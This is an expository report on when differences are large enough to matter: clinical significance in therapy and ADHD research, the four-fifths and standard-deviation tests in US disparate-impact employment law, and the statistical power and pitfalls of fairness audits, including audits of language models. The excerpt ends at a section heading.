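In a master's thesis, *Client Satisfaction and Meaningful Change in Psychotherapy*, Ankuta (1988) tested whether clients who met Jacobson's criteria were more satisfied with their therapy. The 75 clients had attended a university clinic and filled in a symptom checklist before and after treatment. Ankuta put the 25 who met both criteria in one group and divided the other 50 by how much their scores had improved. Three clients had no satisfaction data.

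| Group | Clients | Average satisfaction (lower is more satisfied) |
|---|---|---|
| Met both criteria | 23 | 2.17 |
| Larger improvement, criteria not met | 24 | 2.64 |
| Least improvement | 25 | 3.23 |

The clients who met the criteria were more satisfied than those who improved least (p = 0.004). Ankuta also concluded that they were more satisfied than the middle group, but the p-value for that comparison was 0.21. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to +1.2 points, so the study doesn't show whether clients who crossed the cutoff were more satisfied than those who only improved.

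Even the clearer result is weak evidence about daily life. The satisfaction items covered symptom relief and the amount of change, so some association with symptom scores would be expected. The clients who improved least had also started with milder symptoms on several scales, including depression, which left them less room to improve.

Veronika Karpenko and three colleagues (2009) tested the link to functioning more directly, using data from the Multimodal Treatment Study, an ADHD treatment trial, to compare changes in children's symptoms with changes in five areas of functioning. *The Relation Between Change in Symptoms and Functioning in Children with ADHD* (Owens, Johannes and Karpenko, 2009) summarizes the results. Symptoms and functioning changed together more often than chance would explain. But among children whose symptoms had not changed by the Jacobson-Truax criteria, up to 52%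 had reliably improved in functioning, depending on the area. And fewer than half of the children whose symptoms improved got on reliably better with their parents.

Owens and colleagues then studied 64 children with ADHD in a school programme in a low-income part of Ohio. Teachers filled in daily report cards, and clinicians advised teachers and parents. Parents and teachers rated each child's symptoms and impairment at the start and end of the school year. The table groups children by whether an adult's ratings showed a reliable improvement in symptoms, and gives the share of each group who reliably improved in each area of functioning, as rated by the same adult.

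| Area of functioning | Parents: symptoms improved | Parents: symptoms not improved | Teachers: symptoms improved | Teachers: symptoms not improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting on with other children | 31% | 4% | 42% | 0% |
| Schoolwork | 29% | 9% | 43% | 7% |
| Self-esteem | 25% | 10% | 23% | 0% |
| Relationship with the adult doing the rating | 43% | 25% | 27% | 0% |
| Family life (parents) or classroom (teachers) | 36% | 9% | 62% | 13% |
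| Overall | 53% | 13% | 74% | 20% |

Children whose symptoms improved were about four times as likely as other children to improve overall, but in almost every specific area, most of them did not reliably improve. The averages obscured this because these children became less impaired as a group.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from crude measurement. A single question, answered from 0 to 6, measured each area of functioning. If the parents' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 and a reliability of 0.75, which are plausible values, the smallest reliable change would be 2.4 points. A child whose impairment fell from 4 to 2 would then count as unchanged, even though a parent might be delighted with the improvement.

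The link between symptoms and functioning also seems to depend on the treatment. In Karpenko's data, about half of the children without clinically significant symptom change had reliably better social skills. In the Ohio programme, at most 3% of all the children got on better with their peers without an improvement in symptoms. The studies measured social life differently, but two-thirds of the children in Karpenko's data had received intensive social skills training at a summer programme, and the Ohio children had none. If the training explains the difference, researchers can't assume that a link found for one treatment holds for another.

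The gap is even wider in a recent trial with adults. Crespín, Corrales and colleagues (2026), in *Does Attention‐Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Predominant Presentation Matter?*, analysed 80 adults with ADHD who received either 6 or 12 sessions of group therapy. Symptoms reliably improved in 94.5% of them, but everyday functioning reliably improved in only 35.6% on one scale and 41.2% on another. Unreliable functioning scales are less likely to explain the gap here, because their internal consistency at the start (0.69 and 0.81) was similar to that of the ADHD symptom scale (0.72). However, the trial admitted only people with high symptom scores and had no untreated group, so regression to the mean may have inflated the 94.5%.

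The choice of outcome also affected which course looked better. The short course improved symptoms more, as rated by partners and relatives, while the long course produced larger long-term gains in functioning.

Drug trials show a similar pattern. *Systematic review of quality of life and functional outcomes* covers placebo-controlled trials of ADHD medication. In all but two of the studies of children and adolescents, standardized effects were larger for symptoms than for quality of life or functioning. This comparison is of limited use, because effects that are equal in standard deviations may not matter equally to a child.

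Symptoms can be fairly strongly related to how well people function. In *Long-term functional outcome in adult prison inmates with ADHD receiving OROS-methylphenidate*, correlations between symptoms and a clinician's rating of global functioning reached −0.74 after a year of treatment. But that rating takes symptoms into account, which would strengthen the correlation. The inmates' quality of life was less closely related to their symptoms.

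### When measures in one trial disagree

Parents and teachers often disagree about the same child. In the Ohio study, teachers' reports of improved symptoms were not significantly associated with parents' reports of functioning in any area. Both may be right, since a child can become calmer in class and stay just as difficult at home.

De Los Reyes and Kazdin, in *When the Evidence Says, "Yes, No, and Maybe So"* (2008), ask what to conclude when a trial uses ten measures and only some favour the treatment. They argue that no single measure is the right one, and that researchers often emphasize the favourable results and say little about the rest. Readers may then think the results were clearer than they were.

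They propose classifying the whole pattern of findings. A treatment has the "best evidence for change" if at least 80% of the findings show a difference, with at least three findings from each of three or more informants, measures and methods of analysis. If more than 50% do, the change is "probable". A separate category covers effects that appear consistently in one informant's ratings. If mothers regularly report improvement and teachers don't, the treatment may work mainly at home.

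This protects well against selective reporting, but the percentages are conventions, and they count statistically significant results. Suppose a treatment truly improves all ten outcomes and the trial has 60% power to detect each improvement. On average, six of the ten results will be significant, so the treatment will typically rate as "probable" only because the trial was too small. De Los Reyes and Kazdin suggest also looking at the range of effect sizes, which helps, although small trials produce scattered effect sizes too.

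In *Identifying Evidence-Based Interventions for Children and Adolescents*, De Los Reyes and Kazdin (2009) applied the scheme to nine trials of therapy for child anxiety and seven of training for parents of children with conduct problems. Because they included only trials that had already found at least one significant benefit, their review can help show where these treatments work, but not how often they fail.

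### The case for a standard rule

Defenders of the Jacobson-Truax method can accept much of this criticism and still want to keep it. If every research team chose its own evidence of a better life, readers could hardly compare trials. Owens and colleagues used the reliable change index partly for this reason, even though their study shows how much a symptom score can miss. Blampied values the index because it focuses on individuals instead of group averages. And a cutoff based on healthy people, unlike a p-value, at least provides a standard from outside the trial.

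The best evidence for the defenders comes from *Approaches to denote treatment outcome*, which compared the method's categories with independent ratings of 5,900 Dutch outpatients. Trained research nurses, who had not seen the patients' questionnaires, rated how much each patient had improved. The association between their ratings and the categories was 0.50 to 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. When the two disagreed, the questionnaire categories usually indicated a better outcome than the nurses' ratings did.

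Raw change scores had associations of 0.61 to 0.67 with the nurses' ratings. Sorting patients into categories probably loses information, but these figures don't show how much, because the researchers used a different coefficient for the raw scores, one that tends to give higher values for the same data.

This is good evidence that the categories reflect something an outsider can recognize. But the nurses rated how ill patients were, not whether they had returned to work. The critics have shown that reliable symptom change is a poor substitute for measuring functioning, at least in ADHD, where most of the evidence here comes from. The Ohio results suggest that it is still informative, and the critics have not shown otherwise.

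It seems best to keep the standard rule but describe its result as "reliably improved and in the healthy range on this questionnaire," which is accurate and lets readers compare trials. Researchers should call a result "clinically significant" only if they also have some evidence about daily life.

### Whose judgement counts?

People can disagree about whether a treatment worked even when there is good evidence about patients' daily lives. In 1977 Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley named three interested parties in therapy: the client, the mental health professional and society. They thought an outcome was fully favourable only if it satisfied all three. Ankuta assumed that a return to the normal range would satisfy all three, but the ADHD studies make this doubtful, since a child's symptoms can improve while schoolwork and friendships do not.

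Clients may also view their treatment more positively than their symptom scores would suggest. The psychiatrist Mark Zimmerman told MDedge, a medical news site, that many patients with depression call their treatment very or extremely helpful even though their symptoms have not fallen by 50%, the usual threshold for a response. They may be coping better or enjoying life more. Some may give higher ratings to be kind to their therapist.

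The payer is a fourth party. An insurer may care mainly about hospital stays, and could reasonably decline to fund an expensive therapy that patients like but that works no better than a cheap one. That is a judgement about how to spend money, and it doesn't show that the patients are wrong about their own lives. (Applicants and employers can disagree in a similar way about how large a fairness gap has to be before it matters.)

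No single party's judgement seems like it should settle every question. Clients are usually the best judges of their own distress, and a clinician needs a specific reason to overrule them, such as evidence that a patient feels wonderful because of mania. When the goal is to stop a boy from hitting his sister, her account should count for more than his. If researchers average these judgements, a boy who feels much better but still hits his sister can be rated as moderately improved, which doesn't match either child's experience.

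## When have law and regulators treated a gap between groups as large enough?

Since the 1970s, American courts and agencies have used two numerical tests to decide whether a gap between groups in hiring needs an explanation. The tests often produce opposite results because the four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap, while the standard-deviation test measures how easily chance could have produced it.

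Both tests belong to the law of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a rule that applies to everyone but excludes one group much more often than another, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which concerned a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified black workers at a higher rate. The Court based its decision on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

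A case has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out clearly:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

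The numerical tests apply at step 1. If a gap passes them, the employer has to justify the practice, but the gap alone doesn't establish unlawful discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, and a higher rate generally doesn't. If an employer hires 20% of white applicants and 14% of black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

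The rule also makes exceptions in both directions, though people often leave them out. The appeals judge William Kayatta quotes them in a footnote to *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

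The agencies recognized in 1978 that a gap can be statistically significant without being practically significant, and the reverse. But the rule gives no way to tell whether a gap of less than a fifth is practically significant.

### Two or three standard deviations

The other test comes from two Supreme Court cases of 1977. *Castaneda v. Partida* was about grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years, 339 of the 870 people summoned were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt that a selection was random if the difference between the expected and observed numbers was "greater than two or three standard deviations".

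The courts use "standard deviation" here to mean the standard error, so the test is an ordinary significance test. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05 and three to about 0.003. "Greater than two or three" is a strange way to state a threshold because, as Kayatta points out, any number that meets it is greater than two. Most federal courts have since settled on 1.96.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Supreme Court applied the same arithmetic to hiring. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were black. In the area including the city, 15.4% of teachers were black, which implies about 62 black hires and a shortfall of 6.5 standard deviations. But the city had its own policy of recruiting black teachers. Excluding the city, the figure was 5.7%, which implies about 23 black hires and a shortfall of only 1.7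 standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which comparison was right. The choice of comparison group could determine the result, as could the choice of a normal sample in Kendall's comparisons.

### Opposite answers

The table applies both tests to two invented employers.

| People selected | Selection ratio | Four-fifths threshold | Standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
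|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 and 5 of 10 | 0.60 | fails | 0.9 | no |
| 24,500 of 50,000 and 25,000 of 50,000 | 0.98 | passes | 3.2 | yes |

A small employer can fail the four-fifths threshold even when two more hires from the less-selected group would have closed the gap completely. If every applicant has a 50% chance of selection and each of two groups has ten applicants, the ratio of the groups' selection rates will fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time. With numbers this small, the threshold alone provides very little information about whether the employer favors one group.

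The large employer's selection rates differ by one percentage point. At these rates, a gap of that size becomes statistically significant with about 19,200 applicants per group. An applicant's chances are nearly the same in either group, but the gap still adds up to 500 people.

The Guidelines' exceptions work fairly well for the small employer, since its gap rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. They are much less helpful for the large employer. Its gap counts only if it is also practically significant, and someone has to decide whether a one-point gap meets that test.

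### The Boston hair tests

In *Jones v. City of Boston*, the courts considered a gap of almost exactly this size. From 1999 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Officers who tested positive lost their jobs unless they agreed to rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days. Ten black plaintiffs, most of them former officers, denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives with types of hair common among black people. The department's experts disputed this.

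From 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of roughly 10,800 tests on white officers and cadets (0.3%). The gap is one percentage point, or 7.14 standard deviations by the department's calculation. At the white rate, about 12 tests on black officers and cadets would have been positive instead of 55.

The department objected to adding up the eight years, because many of the same people took the test every year and their results were not independent. The objection is reasonable, and the combined figure of 7.14 may overstate the evidence, but the appeals court set it aside because the department had barely developed it. Single-year results show how arbitrary the cutoff can be. In 2003, 6 of 529 black officers and 3 of 1,260 white officers tested positive, a significant difference of 2.01 standard deviations. In 2006, the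 figures were 5 of 522 and 2 of 1,289, and the difference of 1.95 was not significant, even though black officers were then about six times as likely as white officers to test positive, up from about five times in 2003.

The trial judge ruled for the department in 2012. The gap was statistically significant, but he held that it also had to be practically significant, as measured by the four-fifths rule. Califano and Kappelman (2012), two lawyers who wrote about the ruling, report that black officers' pass rate was at least 97% of white officers' pass rate. The plaintiffs wanted to compare failures, but the judge replied that the rule concerns selection, not exclusion.

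### Counting passes or failures

The outcome depends on whether pass rates or failure rates are compared. The table below uses the Boston figures and two invented cases from Kayatta's opinion, both set in a department with 500 black and 1,200 white officers. Each ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, and a ratio under 0.8 fails.

| Case | Ratio of rates of passing or keeping the job | Ratio of rates of failing or losing the job |
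|---|---|---|
| Boston hair tests | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 90 black officers fired, no white officers | 0.82 | 0 |
| 1 black officer fired, no white officers | 0.998 | 0 |

In these three cases, the result depends on whether a court counts the officers who keep their jobs or those who lose them, and it is the same for 90 firings as for one. All three cases pass if the court counts the officers who keep their jobs, including the case in which 18% of black officers and no white officers are fired, but all three fail if it counts those who lose them, including the case with a single firing.

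When a court compares pass rates, a test that more than 80% of every group passes will always satisfy the rule, however unevenly the failures are distributed. No group's pass rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio between any two groups' rates must be above 0.8. The same problem arises with error rates when the rule is applied to correct decisions. In the earlier example, a system wrongly rejected qualified applicants from one group twice as often as those from another, but the ratio of correct decisions was 0.89, which would satisfy the rule.

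Kayatta also gives an example about pay, in which the department gives raises to 12 of 1,200 white officers and 3 of 500 black officers. The ratio is 0.6, so the rule would flag the gap, though it would affect far fewer people than the 90 firings, and much less severely.

These examples seriously weaken the case for using the ratio as a decisive test, as the department wanted to, but they are less of a problem for the Guidelines read as a whole. The gap in raises is only 0.8 standard deviations and rests on small numbers, so the exception for large gaps would probably excuse it. But the 90 firings would probably count as significant in both statistical and practical terms.

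### Should the gap also have to be large?

In 2014, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, reversed the trial judge and held that the officers did not have to show practical significance at step 1. In the opinion, Kayatta first acknowledged that the Guidelines can reasonably be read as requiring practical significance. He also acknowledged that very small gaps are unlikely to come from hidden intent to discriminate, and that it is hard to be confident that any replacement practice would shrink a gap that is already small.

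The main argument against the requirement is that nobody can define practical significance even roughly. Statisticians have a generally accepted cutoff for chance but none for importance, so a judge would have little beyond intuition for deciding whether a gap was large enough to justify a lawsuit. Juries would struggle to apply such a standard, and employers could not predict the results. The only available threshold was four-fifths. The court had already refused to let a plaintiff rely on it in an earlier case with a small sample, and it now refused to let an employer use it when the sample was large.

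Kayatta also doubted that any single measure of size could work, because importance depends on what happens to people. A drug may be acceptable if it slightly increases mild side effects, but not if it increases deaths by the same amount. A result on one part of a promotion test affects an employee less than a result that labels a police officer a drug user and ends their career. This is close to Kazdin's view that no fixed amount of symptom change can be the threshold for every therapy.

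The rest of the process also reassured the court. Small gaps rarely reach statistical significance without a very large sample, and an employer with a good reason for its practice can defend it at step 2. At step 3, the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative would produce a smaller gap, which is much easier when the original gap is large. The court also saw little reason to keep a practice that serves no business need just because it harms few people.

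Other judges and lawyers disagree. In *Waisome v. Port Authority*, a 1991 case about promotions, the appeals court in New York found no disparate impact where a gap was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude". The reference manual on scientific evidence for federal judges advises that when a disparity is negligible, there is no reason to worry about its statistical significance. Stenger (2015) argues for practical significance in a law review article, *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*. The Boston department's lawyers had argued that an employer who promotes 9.1% of black employees and 9.9% of white employees should not have to defend itself merely because it has enough employees for the gap to be statistically significant.

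The court's argument from predictability seems weaker than it first looks. The 5% cutoff is predictable because people agreed to use it, and they could also agree on a margin for each kind of decision. A predictable test can still measure the wrong thing. Under the court's rule, two employers with identical selection rates can get different results because one has more applicants. But the court was right that four-fifths is a poor margin for a test that almost everyone passes, and the consequences for the officers were serious enough that a one-point gap could well be material.

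The Boston case depended largely on the later steps, as the court had predicted. In December 2016 the court ruled that the hair test was "indisputably" job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice*. It left a jury to decide whether the department should have adopted the alternative of following up positive results with random urine tests. By then the case was more than eleven years old. This partly supports the employers, because an employer that can justify a practice may still have to spend a decade in court doing so.

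### From a screening rule to a definition of fairness

Computer scientists who work on fairness have often used the four-fifths rule without its exceptions or the legal steps that follow it. Elizabeth Watkins and Jiahao Chen criticize this in *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact*. They argue that researchers took one part of the law, turned it into a "disparate impact" metric, and built it into popular software for checking models. Under the law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely, but people using the software can easily treat it as the definition of an unfair model, and can treat a ratio above 0.8 as proof that a model is fair.

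Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim make a related criticism in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They argue that the rule is crude because it flags some practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do. Significance tests on selection rates are more robust, but they have the same basic limitation of measuring only who gets selected. The screening system in the earlier example had a selection ratio of 0.98 but rejected qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A.

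Raghavan and Kim also worry about developers using such a test as a target. Suppose a hiring model selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.67. If the developer picked four more people from the second group at random, the ratio would rise to 0.8. The model would then satisfy the rule without being any better at recognizing good applicants in that group, and an auditor who looked only at the ratio could not tell.

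Conservative critics of disparate impact worry that any threshold for outcomes gives employers a reason to manage the outcomes directly. Their best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). On a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of black and Hispanic candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

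### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. That September the EEOC announced that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, as Representative Bobby Scott recounts in a letter to the agency's chair.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026. It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. The opinion would change all three steps of a case:

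- Plaintiffs would need strong evidence that the specific practice caused the gap.
- Courts would presume that practices such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and employers would lose only if a practice was irrational or arbitrary.
- Plaintiffs would have to prove that an alternative was just as effective, including in its cost.

The opinion specifically targets the Guidelines' rules for validating tests, which means showing that they predict job performance, and a separate set of guidelines on affirmative action. It doesn't propose a number to replace four-fifths, but it notes that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. Cohen made much the same point when he complained that the null hypothesis is always false. This point could equally well support a rule that ignores small gaps and acts on large ones.

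Under the opinion, the size of a gap matters only as evidence of the employer's motives. A large gap with an innocent cause would not make the employer liable, however many qualified people were excluded. Given the same data, someone who cares mainly about the effect on applicants would choose a different margin from someone looking for hidden intent. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the applicants' side in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that AI screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, so all such tools should still face legal scrutiny over whether they measure what the job requires.

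Several agencies acted on the opinion or took similar positions that summer. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the Guidelines. On August 7 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the four-fifths rule in a footnote as one of several "suspect" methods for assessing disparities. The footnote also lists Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small samples, so the FTC is suspicious of tests of chance as well as tests of size. The footnote cites a court case for each method but doesn't explain what is wrong with the methods.

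The EEOC, meanwhile, planned to withdraw the Guidelines themselves. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency scheduled the withdrawal of the interpretive parts, which include the framework for validating tests, for November 2026, effective January 2027. Withdrawing the recordkeeping requirements is a separate proposal that requires public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed withdrawal had gone to the White House for review. Even if the EEOC keeps to this schedule, the Guidelines would remain in effect through December 2026.

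### What still binds employers

Title VII still covers disparate impact, and only Congress or the courts can change that. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, although employers who are sued will probably use the opinion's arguments. Rejected applicants can still sue, and state agencies can still enforce their own laws. The FTC's statement also says it does not override other federal, state or local laws.

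Withdrawing the Guidelines could leave some employers worse off. The National Law Review notes that they would lose an officially approved way to show that a test is job-related, while still facing liability. They would also lose the EEOC's general assurance that a ratio above 0.8 is not evidence of adverse impact. That assurance never bound the courts, which give the Guidelines weight only as far as they find them persuasive. But without it, the most widely used numerical test left would be statistical significance, which counts against large employers with small gaps. In the First Circuit, such an employer already can't defend itself at step 1 by arguing that the gap is small.

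New York City regulates hiring software more than most places do, but it hasn't set a threshold for the gap between groups either. Under Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Neither the law nor the city's rules requires a particular ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination case. The rules do set a threshold for group size, letting auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

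For tools that score candidates, the New York audit compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can make a tool's results look much more equal than they are in practice. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by half a standard deviation, the ratio was 0.67 with a cutoff midway between the averages but 0.27 with a very high one. An employer that interviews only the top few percent of candidates could therefore publish a ratio much higher than the one its own interview decisions produce.

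The European Union's AI Act also doesn't specify how large a difference between groups has to be before a developer must act. It classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, and requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and to take appropriate steps against them.

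## How small a gap can a fairness audit detect?

An audit needs enough records to detect the smallest gap that people consider too large, and many audits don't have them. The size of the gap an audit can detect is usually limited by the number of people in the smallest group, and often by only a fraction of them.

### The smallest group sets the limit

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that an audit has a given power to detect, usually 80%. Economists use the same calculation to plan trials of development programmes, and the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives a version with a multiplier of 2.8. For a gap between two rates, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups, the formula is:

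minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × standard error

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. An observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and 80% of the time it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap. A more general formula from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, allows for other choices, such as 90% power, which raises the multiplier to about 3.2.

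Suppose an auditor compares true-positive rates, here the share of qualified applicants that a system selects. The rate is about 80%, and the records include 5,000 qualified applicants from one group and 60 from the other. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/5,000 + 1/60)), or 5.2 points, so the minimum detectable gap is about 15 points. If the system really selected 80% of qualified applicants in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one, the audit would miss the gap about half the time.

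| Qualified applicants in larger group | Qualified applicants in smaller group | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 | 14.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 14.5 points |
| 5,000 | 120 | 10.3 points |
| 5,000 | 560 | 5.0 points |

Adding 60 people to the smaller group cuts the minimum detectable gap by more than a quarter, while adding almost a million to the larger group does not visibly change it.

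If 20% of each group is qualified, the 60 qualified applicants come from a group of 300 and the 5,000 from a group of 25,000. All 300 count towards the selection rate. If that rate is about 20%, the audit can detect a gap in selection rates as small as 6.5 points, less than half the smallest gap it can detect in true-positive rates. An auditor who reports only the total number of applicants therefore makes the error rates look much better tested than they are.

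*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses pairs of prompts to check whether a model refuses requests more often for one group than another. Only the pairs in which the model refuses one request and answers the other are informative. If there are nine such pairs among 50, the refusals in about 91% of them have to fall on the same group for the check to have 80% power. *Qistas* made this calculation before testing any model, and raised the number of pairs from 30 to 50 as a result.

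*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates a related limit, the smallest observed disparity that could be significant at each group size. In the example with 60 qualified applicants, this is 1.96 × 5.2, or about 10 points. If the true gap is 5 points, the audit will detect it only about one time in six, and the gap it reports in those cases will be at least twice the true one.

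An auditor who didn't calculate the minimum detectable gap in advance can still do so afterwards, using the standard error from the actual data. According to another post on the World Bank's blog, this is acceptable for trials, as long as researchers don't calculate power from the observed effect. Power calculated that way only restates the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05, for instance, always gives a power of about 50%.

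### Large gaps with little evidence

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested how well the minimum detectable gap explains which gaps are significant. They generated records of 12,000 synthetic patients for each of 16 medical prediction tasks, such as predicting diabetes or sepsis, and audited the predictions by 15 attributes, including income, race and age. For each attribute, they took the largest gap between any two groups in true-positive or false-positive rates, and counted the tasks in which it was significant.

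Across the 15 attributes, the size of the gap correlated only moderately with statistical significance (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable gap. The table shows four of the attributes and one combination of two attributes.

| Attribute | Average gap | Positive cases in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
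|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27.4 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70.3 points | 3 | 102 points | not tested |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant in fewer tasks, because the smallest racial group had only nine positive cases. The 11-point gap by age was never significant, but the audit could not have reliably detected a gap twice that size. For race and insurance combined, the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 102 points, which is more than the maximum possible gap of 100. The observed gap of 70 points is close to meaningless with only three positive cases.

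The formula in KAISEN is too pessimistic. Twelve of the 15 attributes had gaps below its minimum detectable gap, yet seven of those twelve were significant in all 16 tasks. One likely reason is that the formula uses the smallest group's size for both groups. If the comparison group is much larger, the true minimum is about 30% lower. The largest gap may also be between two bigger groups, or in false-positive rates, which are calculated from different patients. The correlations come from simulated data and only 15 attributes, but they support the view that auditors should report a minimum detectable gap next to each observed one.

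*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) audits software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment. It treats a lack of difference between groups as evidence of no meaningful disparity only if the comparison had at least 80% power.

### Finding a gap in noise

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and report a gap where there is only noise, which happens easily if they ignore the direction of each difference. Suppose a language model explains why it rejected pairs of job applicants who are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In one pair, the woman's explanation is ten words longer, and in the next it is ten words shorter. The average difference is zero, but the average absolute difference is ten words. Since an absolute difference can't be negative, auditors who test whether it typically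 exceeds zero will find a disparity in any model whose explanations vary in length.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) used this kind of test on 400 pairs of explanations from five models. It found significant disparities on all eight of its measures, which included length, tone and hedging, and in all 40 combinations of a measure with an attribute such as race or religion. But any 400 numbers above zero, however small, give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷ on this test. The study's main p-values run from about 10⁻⁶² to 10⁻⁶⁷, so they show little more than that the explanations were not identical. To show that the groups' names mattered, the study would have needed a baseline, such as the difference between explanations for two names from the same group.

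Veldanda also reported signed differences, which show which group's value was higher, and only 4 of 25 were significant. For example, women's explanations were on average 17 words longer than men's, and Muslims' contained fewer distinct reasons than Christians'. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 tests, so some of these gaps may be real, but the evidence is far weaker than the headline result suggests. The comparison between models has the same flaw. Qwen3 32B's absolute differences in length were 5.9 times those of LLaMA 3.3 70B, but this may only mean that its explanations vary more in length.

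Another way to mistake noise for a gap is to take the largest difference among many groups and judge it as if there were only two. Suppose a system gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and each group has 100 applicants. With two groups, the observed selection rates will differ by about 6 points on average. With six groups, the average difference between the highest and lowest rates will be about 13 points.

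Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, caught themselves making this mistake. Their benchmark gives language models invented job applications, loan applications and medical cases. Each appears in six versions that differ only in a name suggesting the person's race and gender. An early draft compared the spread of scores across the six versions with the difference between two runs of the same case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that, with normally distributed noise and no disparity at all, the expected ratio depends only on the number of groups:

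| Number of groups | Expected ratio with no disparity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Nearly all of the 2.4 was therefore an artefact. Comparing the spread of six groups with the spread of six draws from the model's own noise corrects this. The correction reduced the number of results above the noise level from 32 of 40 to 10. Most of those ten came from settings where the model gave almost the same answer every time, so the noise estimate was close to zero and the ratio was unreliable.

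Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many standard measures of disparity across groups are statistically biased, and can be especially misleading when some groups have few members. When Lum and colleagues corrected for this bias in a real dataset, disparities that had been statistically significant no longer were.

### When the same system gives different answers

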